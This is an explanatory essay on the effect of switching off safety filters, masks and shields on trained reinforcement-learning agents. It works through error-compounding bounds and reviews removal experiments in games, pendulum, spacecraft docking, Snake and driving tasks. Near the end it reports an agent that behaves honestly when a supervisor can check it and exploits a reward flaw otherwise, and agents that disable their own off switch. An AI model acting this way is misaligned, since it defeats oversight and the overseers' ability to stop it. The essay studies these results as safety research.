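For safety constraints, u is also unlikely to be small. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that recoverability requires every inferior action to do little damage, which is often unrealistic in risk-sensitive environments. This objection is strongest for a filter that switches to a backup controller at the last safe moment, when the next action may be impossible to undo. A filter that acts far earlier, or blocks actions overcautiously, may have a much lower u.

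u is a maximum, so a single disastrous action sets its value even if all other disagreements are trivial. Liu and colleagues study a teacher that takes over only when the harm from the learner's action would exceed a threshold p. Their bound has one part for the small errors that the teacher ignores and another for the large ones. We can split a removal effect similarly. Disagreements that add at most p each contribute no more than pT in total, and the others contribute at most u each.

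Suppose the unconstrained robot disagrees in 30 per cent of its own states. Nearly all of these disagreements add at most 0.01 to the cost-to-go, but in one state out of a thousand the robot does something that adds as much as 50. Over 100 steps, uTε gives 50 × 100 × 0.3 = 1,500, which is uninformative because an episode can't cost more than 100. The split version gives 0.01 × 100 + 50 × 100 × 0.001 = 6. To use it, the experimenter needs to know roughly how much each kind of disagreement adds to the cost-to-go, which an intervention counter doesn't record.

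### The same bound with discounting

Much of reinforcement learning uses a discount factor, γ, instead of a fixed horizon. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the visitation shift in this setting. If we add up the differences between the two discounted state-visitation distributions over all states, ignoring their signs, then

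total visitation shift ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)] × (average disagreement in the constrained agent's states)

The proof tracks the probability of reaching each state instead of following individual runs. When the agents disagree, some probability moves to different next states, in proportion to how strongly they disagree. The unconstrained agent's policy then determines where that probability goes at each later step. It may never return to where it would have been, but discounting limits its total weight over all later steps to 1/(1 − γ) times the amount that first moved.

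The total shift can't exceed 2, which it reaches when the two agents have no states in common. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198, so at a disagreement rate of about 0.01 the bound no longer rules out that case. The discounted bound therefore stops limiting the shift at about the same point as T²ε stops being useful, when the disagreement rate reaches one over the horizon.

A further theorem in the same paper turns the shift into a bound on cost. It contains a function of the state that can be chosen freely. If we set this function to zero and let each step cost between 0 and 1, we get

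J(unconstrained) − J(constrained) ≤ (same-state difference in immediate cost) / (1 − γ) + [2γ / (1 − γ)²] × (average disagreement)

The first part corresponds to the same-state term from the previous section, and the second is an upper bound on the visitation term. With γ = 0.99, the disagreement rate is multiplied by 19,800, about twice T² for T = 100.

Achiam and colleagues mostly set the free function to the old policy's expected future total instead. The same-state part then compares costs-to-go, and the multiplier includes the largest average change from letting the new policy take one action before the old policy resumes. This change is closely related to u. The bound is tighter when the change is small, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² has to remain, as the side corridor shows, because the disagreement rate is still measured on the old policy's states.

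These guarantees were too cautious for training. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes 1/(1 − γ)² equal to 40,000. They note that penalties of this kind become steep when γ is close to 1, so an update that used them would change the policy very little. Their algorithm therefore limits the size of each update instead.

### Accidents and intentions

The same arithmetic applies to imitation and constraint removal, but the disagreements have different causes. An imitation learner tries to copy the expert, so its mistakes are accidents, and they lead to states in which it has had no training. An unconstrained agent may deviate because it prefers the blocked action.

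A competent agent may do well after a deviation. If the filter was blocking a safe shortcut, the unconstrained robot can take it, deliver the parcel and perform better than it did with the filter. Frequent disagreement can also be harmless. In an example from Syed and Schapire, an expert has two equally good actions in every state and picks one at random, while an apprentice always picks the same one. They disagree half the time but earn the same total reward. With T = 100 and ε = 0.5, the formula T²ε gives 5,000, although the actual effect is zero.

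Competence can also make the missed effect larger. The effect of a slip by the digit-copying program lasts until the next slip, but an agent whose goal favors a place, like the unconstrained robot in the side corridor, will stay there or keep returning. The filter's designer also chose which actions to block based on the harm they were expected to do. An imitation learner that errs with probability 0.001 per step mostly makes small errors, whereas a well-designed filter that intervenes with the same probability may be preventing a collision each time.

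In an intermediate case, an agent that trained with its filter on may prefer the blocked action without ever having experienced what follows. When the filter is removed, it takes that action on purpose and then reaches unfamiliar states, much as an imitation learner does after a mistake.

The bound is useful for ruling effects out. If it is 0.5 and only an effect above 5 would matter, the experimenter can stop testing. A bound of 80 isn't evidence of a large effect, because it would be the same whether the filter prevents disasters, blocks harmless detours or does damage. A longer log wouldn't distinguish these cases, since it only makes the estimate of ε more precise.

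### When is quadratic growth unavoidable?

The 2010 theorem takes the error rate as given, so it leaves open whether a better learner could avoid the quadratic growth. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study what any learner can achieve after seeing N expert runs in an environment with S states. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, plain copying has an error rate of about S/N, which becomes an extra loss of about ST²/N under the 2010 theorem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method does better in the worst case, apart from constant factors.

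This remains true when the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert about the states it reaches, as DAgger does. The hard cases contain states that the learner never visited during its N episodes. In those states, it doesn't know what the expert would do or where its own actions lead, so it has to guess, and in the worst environments it can't recover from a wrong guess. DAgger's better guarantee still holds because it depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the number of expert runs needed for a given accuracy grows with T² for plain copying and with uT for DAgger.

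Rajaraman and colleagues also point out a weakness in Ross and Bagnell's original 2010 example. A learner that copies the expert matches it perfectly there after a single demonstration, and a learner only does badly if it has somehow ended up with an error rate of ε. This gap was important for imitation learning, but it doesn't matter for a removal test, because the unconstrained agent already exists with some disagreement rate and nobody is training it to agree. The example is therefore enough to show that a given ε in the constrained states can go with an effect of T²ε.

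*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to every action, as it would with a perfect simulator. The learner's performance loss can then grow with T^1.5 instead of T², and the paper proves that this is the slowest growth possible in general. If T goes from 100 to 400, the loss grows by a factor of 8 instead of 16. To achieve this, the learner has to plan ahead so that mistakes at different steps offset each other. The paper compares this to a car that has left the road and can get back only if the driver knows where the road is.

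A 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra is more optimistic. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), it shows that episode length may not hurt imitation at all if the learner minimises log loss, the usual training objective for text models. To see how this is possible, suppose the constrained agent doesn't randomise. For any of its runs, the probability that the unconstrained agent would have acted the same way throughout is the product of the probabilities the unconstrained agent gives to each action. The log loss of the run is minus the logarithm of this product. If the log loss averages L per run, the probability that the unconstrained agent ever departs from the constrained one is at most 1 − e^(−L), and so at most L. If the harm from a run can't exceed R, the effect is at most R × L.

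The horizon doesn't appear in this bound, but either factor can grow with it. If harm can continue at every step, R equals T. If the agent has the same small chance of deviating at each step, L grows with T. For the robot with the shortcut, L is about 1 after 100 steps and about 2 after 200. A learner can keep L low by training on more complete runs, so that its total chance of a mistake stays small even when runs are long. In a removal test, L is a fixed property of the two agents, and there is no reason to expect it to be low if the agent prefers what the filter blocks.

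### Worse than quadratic with continuous actions

All of these bounds count how often two actions differ. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's force or a car's steering angle, an imitation learner will almost never match the expert exactly. Its disagreement rate is therefore close to 1 even if it is off by only a thousandth of a degree, which makes the T²ε bound uninformative. The natural alternative is to measure how far apart the actions are, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that small distances can grow into much larger ones.

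Imitation errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. For some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator has an error in operation that exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The same holds if the imitator adds noise that doesn't depend on the state. In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the data don't reveal which. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be stable in both but wouldn't imitate either expert. A smooth policy that follows the expert's data closely destabilises one of the two systems.

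An instability of this kind can quickly turn a negligible difference into a large one. A gap of one millimetre that grows by 10 per cent per step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps if nothing stops it. If the gap instead shrinks by 10 per cent per step, the gaps at all steps add up to about a centimetre.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several learners on a simulated system built to be difficult in this way. Ordinary copying accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions from noise and can randomise differently in different states, did better, and it improved further when it committed to blocks of four or eight actions at a time. Taking random actions or no actions gave larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than any learned policy, because the system was stable by itself. Ordinary copying can work under some conditions, mainly when the expert's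 demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual path. If the system is unstable without control, however, exponential error growth can cause any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations to fail.

With an external filter on an agent with fixed weights, the filtered and unfiltered agents' actions are exactly equal wherever the filter doesn't intervene. If the agent doesn't randomise, the disagreement rate is the intervention rate, and T²ε holds for steering angles just as it does for left and right turns. The exponential results matter when someone reports the average size of the filter's corrections instead of their number. A filter that projects each action onto the nearest safe one may change a steering angle by only half a degree at a time, but in an unstable system the car may leave the road without those corrections.

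## What happened when researchers switched off masks, shields and backup controllers?

Removing a constraint that intervenes once per episode could have any effect from none to a total loss, so only an experiment can show what happens in a particular case. Several research groups have trained agents in simulation, switched a constraint off without changing the weights, and measured what went wrong. Some agents' performance collapsed, some carried on as before, and one group of agents did far better without its filter.

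### A mask that mostly saved time

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. At each step the agent issues one order, which names a cell on the map, a type of action such as moving or harvesting, and details such as a direction. Usually only two units can take orders, a base and a worker. On the largest map, 24 by 24 cells, an order to any of the other 574 cells does nothing, and the mask stops the agent from choosing them. The agent earns 1 point each time the worker picks up a load or brings one back. A game lasts at most 200 steps.

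For each map size, the researchers trained four agents with the mask on, each from a different random seed, and then ran them with the mask off. The return is the total reward in a game, so higher is better. A wasted order is one sent to a cell without a usable unit or to one of the other player's units.

| Map size | Return with mask | Return without mask | Wasted orders per game without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
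| 4 × 4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 151 |

Lack of time explains at least part of the loss. On the 16 × 16 map, the unmasked agents had at most 34 orders per game left after the wasted ones. Each point takes one successful order, so they couldn't have reached 40 points even if every remaining order had succeeded.

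A wasted order only uses up a step. The game discards it, and the opponent's units stand still in this task, so the board doesn't change. When the unmasked agent picks a valid unit, it acts as the masked agent would, because the network chooses the unit separately from the rest of the order. It therefore reaches the same kinds of board positions as the masked agent, but later. This is still a visitation shift, because the number of steps left is part of the state, but the agent never ends up anywhere like the stairwell.

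We can estimate how the loss splits into the same-state term and the visitation term if we assume that the unmasked agent is equally likely to waste an order in every position. On the 4 × 4 map, the probability of a wasted order is at least 81/200, or about 41 per cent. In the masked agent's states, the unmasked agent's next order would then earn 41 per cent less on average, which gives a same-state loss of about 16 points over a game. The actual loss was only 6.5 points. The visitation term offsets the rest, because a load that the worker fails to pick up at one step is still there at the next. On the 24 × 24 map, the same calculation gives a same-state loss of about 30 points, against an actual loss of 22.6.

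But the assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose the task involves ten positions, and the unmasked agent wastes half of its orders in nine of them and 99 per cent in the tenth. It needs 118 steps on average to get through all ten, and 100 of those are in the tenth position. It therefore wastes 92 per cent of the orders in its own run, but would waste only 55 per cent in the masked agent's states, where each position comes up once. Huang and Ontañón counted wasted orders only in the unmasked agents' own games, so we can't tell from their figures whether the assumption holds.

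The unmasked agents still performed much better than agents that had trained without a mask and been penalized for each invalid order. On the 24 × 24 map, none of the penalty settings produced an average return above 0.5. Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents trained with a mask can still do useful things without it. That seems right for this game, but the mask blocked only harmless mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about masks that block dangerous actions.

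### A pendulum that rarely needed its filter

Hamilton and colleagues tested filters that do block dangerous actions. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each one 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. Each average below therefore covers 1,000 runs. They trained some agents with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's actions, and others with SAC, which also reuses older experience.

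The set-ups also differed in what the agent experienced during training. Some agents trained without a filter, either with or without a penalty for breaking the safety limits. Others trained with a filter, either with or without a penalty for each intervention. For a fifth kind, the algorithm recorded the filter's substitute action as if the agent had chosen it.

In the pendulum task, the agent earns up to 5 points per step for keeping the pendulum upright, and a run lasts 200 steps unless the pendulum tips too far. PPO agents trained with the filter and no penalty averaged 987.8 points with the filter on and 987.6 with it off. The filter never intervened in the 1,000 runs, so the similar scores are unsurprising and don't show that the agents could have coped without it in situations where it would have intervened.

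The SAC agents trained the same way came slightly closer to needing the filter. It intervened 37 times in 1,000 runs, a disagreement rate of 0.000185 per step. With the filter off, the average run lasted 199.8 steps with a standard deviation of 6.1, consistent with 999 runs lasting the full 200 steps and one ending after about seven. The T²ε bound allows an average loss of 7.4 steps per run, while the actual loss was about 0.2.

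The PPO agents whose training data contained the filter's substitute actions depended heavily on the filter. It intervened about 28 times per run and kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps. Without it, the average run lasted 65 steps, and the return fell from 851 to 307. But while the pendulum was up, the agents earned about 4.7 points per step without the filter and 4.3 with it, so the entire loss came from runs that ended early. An exact breakdown of the loss would require the unfiltered agents' rewards in the states the filtered agents reached, but comparing only rewards per step would clearly have led to the wrong conclusion that removing the filter helped.

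### Docking without a speed limiter

In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tasks, a small spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from another spacecraft, and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. If it arrives faster, it crashes. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to about 0.24 at 20 metres. The agent observes only positions and velocities, so it can't directly observe whether the filter is on.

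The largest loss the researchers highlight came from PPO agents trained in two dimensions with a filter and no penalty. This filter simulates what would happen next to decide when to switch to a backup controller. Without the filter, the agents' docking rate fell from 92 to 34 per cent, and their average return fell from 2.02 to −22.39.

The two sets of runs also went through very different states. The filtered craft must rarely have exceeded the speed limit, since each step above it lowers the return by at least 0.1 and the return was still 2.02. The unfiltered craft was above the limit for 148 of 176 steps on average, so about 84 per cent of its steps were in states that the filtered craft almost never reached. The filter intervened in only 28 per cent of the filtered craft's steps.

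These counts also limit how large the same-state term can be. The filter intervened 137 times per run. Each blocked action would have added about 0.11 in speeding penalties at the next step, because the thrusters can change the speed by only about 0.1 metres per second at a time. The same-state term is therefore at most 15 points per run. Speeding accounts for roughly 23 of the 24.4 points that the agents lost, so at least a third of the speeding loss must come from the visitation term. The true share may be much larger, because some of the blocked actions might not have broken the limit straight away.

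The fall in return also needs careful interpretation because Hamilton and colleagues included a speeding penalty in the test score but left it out of the training reward in this set-up. The fall in docking success is fairer evidence, since the agents had trained to dock and lost reward for crashing.

It is less clear that training with the filter caused the loss. Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it, but in this task agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty showed the same pattern. They docked in 73 per cent of runs with the filter and 27 per cent without it. Without the filter, the agents that had trained with it did slightly better than these agents, docking in 34 per cent of runs.

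Agents trained without a filter but with a speeding penalty did much better, docking in 91 per cent of runs with the filter on and 93 per cent with it off. The penalty seems to have mattered more than the absence of a filter during training.

### Intervention counts don't predict the loss

Hamilton and colleagues recorded how often each filter intervened, which gives the disagreement rate for an agent that doesn't randomise, so we can check how well that rate predicts what happens after the filter is removed. The table shows six groups of PPO agents. The minimal filters make the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe.

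| Task and filter | Training | Steps with an intervention, filter on | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D, backup | Filter and penalty | about 0% | 89% | 92% | 0.2% |
| 2D, minimal | Penalty only | 17% | 68% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 2D, backup | Filter and penalty | 18% | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| 2D, backup | Filter only | 28% | 92% | 34% | 84% |
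| 2D, minimal | Filter only | 88% | 96% | 23% | 92% |
| 3D, minimal | Penalty only | 100% | 3% | 80% | 0.2% |

Two of the groups had almost the same intervention rate, 17 and 18 per cent, but when researchers switched off the filter, one lost nothing and the other lost 27 percentage points. The size of the corrections may partly explain the difference, since they were about nine times larger with the backup filter.

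In the last row, removing the filter raised the success rate from 3 to 80 per cent. The filter itself was almost certainly the problem, because it intervened at every step and no kind of agent docked in more than about 3 per cent of runs with it on. As with the robot stopped at the door, a high intervention rate did not mean that the agent needed the filter.

The first row has the opposite explanation. These agents were penalised 0.001 points for each intervention during training, and by the end the filter intervened only once in 1,000 runs. Like the pendulum agents, they did no worse afterwards because there were almost no interventions to remove. The difference between 89 and 92 per cent is probably due to chance. Oddly, the unfiltered agents broke the speed limit for about one step per run, although the filter had almost never intervened. The filter and the violation counter may have used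 slightly different criteria.

Penalizing interventions during training didn't always prevent a drop in success when the filter was switched off. Across eight combinations of docking task and filter for PPO, agents trained with the penalty kept their success rate in four and lost between 14 and 27 percentage points in three. In the eighth, they hardly ever docked even with the filter on. Losses were often much larger without the penalty. With the two minimal filters in the two-dimensional task, agents trained without it lost 73 and 77 points, compared with 14 and 18 for those trained with it. The penalty may have been too small in some cases, since 108 interventions reduced an agent's reward by only 0.11, while docking added 1. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of larger penalties to future work.

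The conclusion can also depend on which outcome is measured. In the three-dimensional task with the backup filter, agents that had trained without a penalty docked in 50 per cent of runs with the filter on and 44 per cent with it off, so removing it slightly reduced their success. But their return rose from −33.3 to −23.5, which makes removal look like an improvement. The filtered craft must have been speeding too, because no other part of the reward could bring the return that low. Filtered runs also lasted longer, at 388 steps compared with 215 for unfiltered runs, which left more time for penalties to accumulate.

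### How much of the variation is chance?

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes learn to depend on a filter. They think it depends partly on the random seed, so some of the ten agents in a group become dependent and others don't. If so, an experimenter who trains only one agent could get either result from a removal test.

Hamilton and colleagues' evidence for this is the large standard deviation around the average success rate. But each docking attempt either succeeds or fails, so the average determines the standard deviation, and a success rate of 34 per cent always gives a standard deviation of 47 points. That figure would be the same whether every agent docked in about a third of its runs or three or four agents always docked and the others never did, so it can't show how much the agents differed. The researchers had the results for each agent and may well be right.

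The paper's appendix contains better evidence that chance matters. For each of the four filters, the researchers trained a new group of ten agents with neither a filter nor a penalty. As far as the paper describes them, these groups were four repeats of one experiment, so they should have had similar success rates when tested without a filter. With PPO in the two-dimensional task, the rates were 47, 37, 27 and 20 per cent, so differences of 20 points between groups of ten agents may mean very little. In three dimensions, the rates ranged only from 23 to 28 per cent.

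This kind of variation matters less for the fall from 92 to 34 per cent, because both figures come from the same ten agents. Another ten agents might lose more or less than 58 points, but a difference between groups can't explain the fall. The 7-point gap between agents trained with and without the filter is far less reliable, because it compares two different groups.

Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO agents become dependent more often than SAC agents. This is hard to judge from docking success because the SAC agents never learned to dock reliably. Their best success rate was 11 per cent, so it could not fall far. Measured by return, SAC agents could be just as vulnerable. In the two-dimensional task with the simulating backup filter, the return of SAC agents trained with the filter and no penalty fell from 0.5 to −49.2 when the filter was switched off.

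### Agents that never learned what the danger costs

Experimenters can separate a filter's immediate help from its effect on training only by testing agents trained with it and agents trained without it, each with the filter on and off. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) did this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, using a two-player version of the game Snake.

Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, a shield calculates the collision risk of every available corridor and blocks those above a threshold, which is 1 per cent in the strict version and 50 per cent in the lenient one.

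Könighofer and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and three with one. Two of the shielded agents also lost 100 points of reward for each blocked action, a setup the researchers call an informed shield. The reward for winning encouraged all four agents to take risks near the other snake. Each agent then played 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
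|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

The four agents won between 906 and 925 games with the shield on, but the gap between the best and the worst grew to 172 games without it. An experimenter who saw only the shielded games might reasonably conclude that all four had learnt to play equally well.

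The shield helped every agent. The one that had trained without it won 43 more games with it on, and the one that had trained with the strict shield and no penalty won 208 more. We can associate the difference of 165 games with training. Luck in the individual games can't explain it, because a win rate measured over 1,000 games is usually accurate to within 2 or 3 percentage points. Luck in training might, because the comparison has only one agent for each kind of training, and the docking results show how much two training runs can differ. But this is less likely, because the same ordering appeared for a more cautious snake on another map.

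According to Könighofer and colleagues, this happens because a shielded snake never collides after a blocked action, so it has no reason to avoid that action. Penalising blocked actions gives it a reason, and this did help, but the penalised agents still did worse without a shield than the agent that had never had one. The researchers suggest that the penalty comes too early. It falls on an action that could lead to a collision several moves later, so the agent may not learn which action causes the crash.

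The agents that trained with a shield also learnt a different way to play. They concentrated on cutting off the other snake and paid less attention to the apples. This strategy is good as long as the shield prevents collisions, but without it the snake ends up in places where a mistake is fatal. Part of the extra loss could therefore come from the change in which states the agent visits. We can't tell how large that part is from wins, rewards and collision counts alone, because we would also need the snakes' positions and the actions that the shield would have blocked.

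Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, found a similar pattern with a simulated car on a curved road with stationary pedestrians. Their filter changes only the steering and is designed to keep the centre of the car at least 4 metres from each pedestrian. They trained one car with no pedestrians, one with pedestrians but no filter, and one with both. Each car then drove 200 test episodes with the filter on and 200 with it off.

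The car trained without pedestrians hit one in 99.5 per cent of episodes with the filter off and 0.5 per cent with it on, so the filter could prevent nearly all collisions by itself. The other two cars had no collisions with the filter on. With it off, the car trained without a filter had collisions in 8.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 44 per cent for the car trained with one. The car trained with the filter had only three collisions during training, so it had hardly any opportunity to learn from them.

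The car that had trained without a filter crashed more often when Ferlez and colleagues moved the pedestrians a metre or two from their usual positions. Its collision rate without the filter rose from 8.5 to 34 per cent, while the rate for the car that had trained with the filter rose from 44 to 60 per cent. With the filter on, both rates stayed at zero. The first car's ability to avoid collisions therefore depended partly on the pedestrians being where they had been in training, and testing it without the filter in those positions alone would have underestimated the risk.

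The Snake and driving results seem to conflict with the docking results, where agents trained without a filter did no better when run without one. The speeding penalty may explain the difference. In Snake and on the road, agents without a filter lost 100 points for a collision, so they experienced the harm and had a reason to avoid it. Docking agents with neither a filter nor a speeding penalty could speed for most of a run and lose nothing until they crashed. When Hamilton and colleagues penalised speeding, agents trained without a filter did very well without one. An agent seems to need both to experience the harm and to be penalised for it to learn to avoid it.

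### How close the cars came

Ferlez and colleagues also recorded the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian in each episode. With the filter on, the distances were mostly above 4 metres. With it off, they were centred near 2.3 metres, the distance at which a collision becomes possible. These distances measure the visitation shift directly, though very coarsely.

It also allows a rough split of the collisions into the two terms. A car that the filter has kept 4 metres away must travel at least another 1.7 metres to hit anyone, which takes about 0.15 seconds at 40 kilometres per hour, the speed that the reward encouraged. If the controller chooses a new steering angle more often than every 0.15 seconds, no single uncorrected action can cause a collision from that distance. The same-state term for collisions is then zero, and nearly all of the 44 percentage points belong to the visitation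 term.

We should expect this from a filter with a safety margin. Its designer makes it act early enough to leave room for recovery, so the actions it blocks would rarely cause harm at the next step. The wider the margin, the less of the harm we can detect by comparing immediate outcomes.

The distances show that the unfiltered cars came closer, but not how long they stayed close or how often the filter would have corrected them. They also measure only the harm the filter was meant to prevent. By the end of training, the car with the filter was hitting the side of the road in 30 per cent of episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the car that trained with pedestrians and no filter. Ferlez and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which steers the car away from pedestrians and towards the kerb.

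## Can training prepare an agent to run without its constraint?

An agent trained behind a filter never reaches the states the filter keeps it out of, so it gets no practice at leaving them. And unless someone adds a penalty, it loses nothing by proposing a blocked action, as with the shielded snakes. Several research groups have changed the training to address one or both problems, while others argue that the filter should stay on.

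The second gap is clearest with a mask. Suppose a robot at the stairwell door has four actions, each with a score of 0, and the mask blocks "go through". Training raises the score of "turn left" to 3 and lowers the other two allowed actions to −1.5 each. The blocked action has no probability, so training leaves its score at 0. The robot now turns left 98 per cent of the time with the mask on. If the mask is removed, it goes through the door 4.6 per cent of the time, more than four times as often as it takes either of the actions whose scores training lowered. In a real network the actions share parameters, so the blocked action's score would drift, but nothing would steer it towards a safe value.

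### Algorithms that ignore overrides and algorithms that adapt

When a filter replaces actions instead of masking them, the effect on learning depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt study this with the model introduced earlier, which they call a modified-action Markov decision process. In this model, a second function can change the policy's action before it reaches the environment.

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action that took place, using the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, even if the filter would block that action. Sarsa is similar but uses the value of the next action instead of the best one. Because a filter can replace the action the policy chooses, Langlois and Everitt define two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen,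 and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, without evaluating individual steps.

Suppose the robot chooses between two corridors. One leads to the stairwell door, where going through earns 10, but nine times out of ten the filter makes the robot stop, which earns 0. The other corridor earns 3. Q-learning values the first corridor at 10, so the robot keeps heading for the door. Empirical Sarsa values it at 1, the average reward with the filter on, so the robot takes the other corridor. If we switch off the filter without further training, the Q-learning robot gets through the door and the Empirical Sarsa robot continues to avoid it. The Empirical Sarsa robot's log would contain few interventions, and the removal test would show little change. But this robot has only learned that the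 filter makes the corridor unrewarding. If someone placed it at the door, it would still try to go through, because Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be optimal without a filter. The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible if the filter always blocks a particular action. The agent's estimate for that action then stays at its initial value. So training with an algorithm that ignores overrides doesn't necessarily prepare an agent to act without them.

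The result also depends on which action the learner records. If it records its own proposal, the filter becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning adapts to it. In the corridor example, Q-learning would then value going through the door at 1 instead of 10 and take the other corridor.

One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments shows that a removal test can be misleading. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor simulates its policy before the real task begins. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.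 The rewards in the table follow from these rules.

| Algorithm | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward with supervisor | Average reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 | 2.7 |

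Removing the supervisor makes no difference to the agent trained with evolution strategies, because it has learned to exploit the flaw while still passing the check. Removal makes the most difference to agents whose misbehaviour the supervisor can see and stop, and Langlois and Everitt consider these agents arguably preferable. If removing a constraint has no effect, then, the agent may not need the constraint, or the constraint may not work.

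Ignoring overrides has a drawback in one of the gridworlds, where the agent can drink whisky that makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore this randomness as they would an override, so they drink the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoid the whisky, but in another gridworld they disable their own off switch.

### SAILR: ending the episode at the first intervention

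Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present an algorithm, SAILR, that trains behind a filter so that the agent can later run without it. SAILR needs a backup policy, such as braking, that is likely to keep the robot safe from the start of an episode. It also needs an estimate of risk. Let Q_b(s, a) be the probability of ending up in an unsafe state if the robot takes action a in state s and the backup policy controls it from then on, with later accidents counting slightly less because of discounting. The filter hands control to the backup policy when

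Q_b(s, a) − Q_b(s, backup) > η

The left-hand side is the advantage, which measures how much riskier the proposed action is than letting the backup policy act immediately. The threshold η in effect limits how much recoverability can be lost by taking the proposed action instead of following the backup policy.

Suppose η is 0.05. Near the stairs, braking carries a risk of 0.02 and rolling forward carries 0.10, so the filter intervenes. If the robot is already tipping over the top step, braking might carry a risk of 0.90 and rolling forward 0.92. The filter then doesn't intervene, because the backup policy would barely reduce the risk. If a rule instead blocked every action above a fixed level of risk, it would block every action there, and the robot would learn nothing.

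When η is 0 and the risk estimates are accurate, the filtered robot is at least as safe as the backup policy. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because the filter removes every action with a positive advantage.

SAILR then trains the policy on a surrogate problem, which differs from the real one after an intervention:

1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm supplies a policy, and the policy acts in the environment behind the filter.
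2. At the first intervention, the backup policy takes over and brings the robot to safety.
3. In the training data, the run ends at the intervention. The record shows the action that the policy proposed, a penalty of 1 and no further reward.
4. The algorithm trains on these edited records and returns to step 1. When the training budget runs out, the final policy can run without the filter.

SAILR closes the second gap by penalizing every blocked proposal, but it doesn't close the first. The agent still never learns how to behave in states the filter keeps it from reaching, and its safety depends on avoiding them.

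Wagener and colleagues prove how safe the final policy is. Their bound contains a learning error, which we can write as ε_L to keep it apart from the disagreement rate ε. It is the difference between the total reward of the best possible policy for the surrogate problem and that of the policy that training actually found. With η at 0 and risk estimates that are not too low,

risk without the filter ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε_L

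Removing the filter raises the risk of an accident by at most the probability that the robot ever proposes a blocked action. This follows from the first-disagreement argument and the fact that an accident counts only once. In the surrogate problem, each such proposal ends the run and incurs a penalty of 1. A policy that always picked an allowed action instead would avoid the penalty and lose no other reward, so the probability of a blocked proposal can't exceed ε_L. If the backup policy's risk is 0.01 and ε_L is 0.05, the unfiltered robot's risk is at most 0.06.

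However, a small ε_L is hard to achieve. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted total can reach 100, and an error of 0.05 is only 0.05% of that range. With a neural network, we also usually can't calculate ε_L, because we don't know how well the best policy would do. It is easier to count the runs in which the final policy still triggers the filter. If that happens in 12 runs out of 1,000, removing the filter adds at most about 1.2 percentage points of accident risk, subject to sampling error.

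### What the SAILR guarantee assumes and costs

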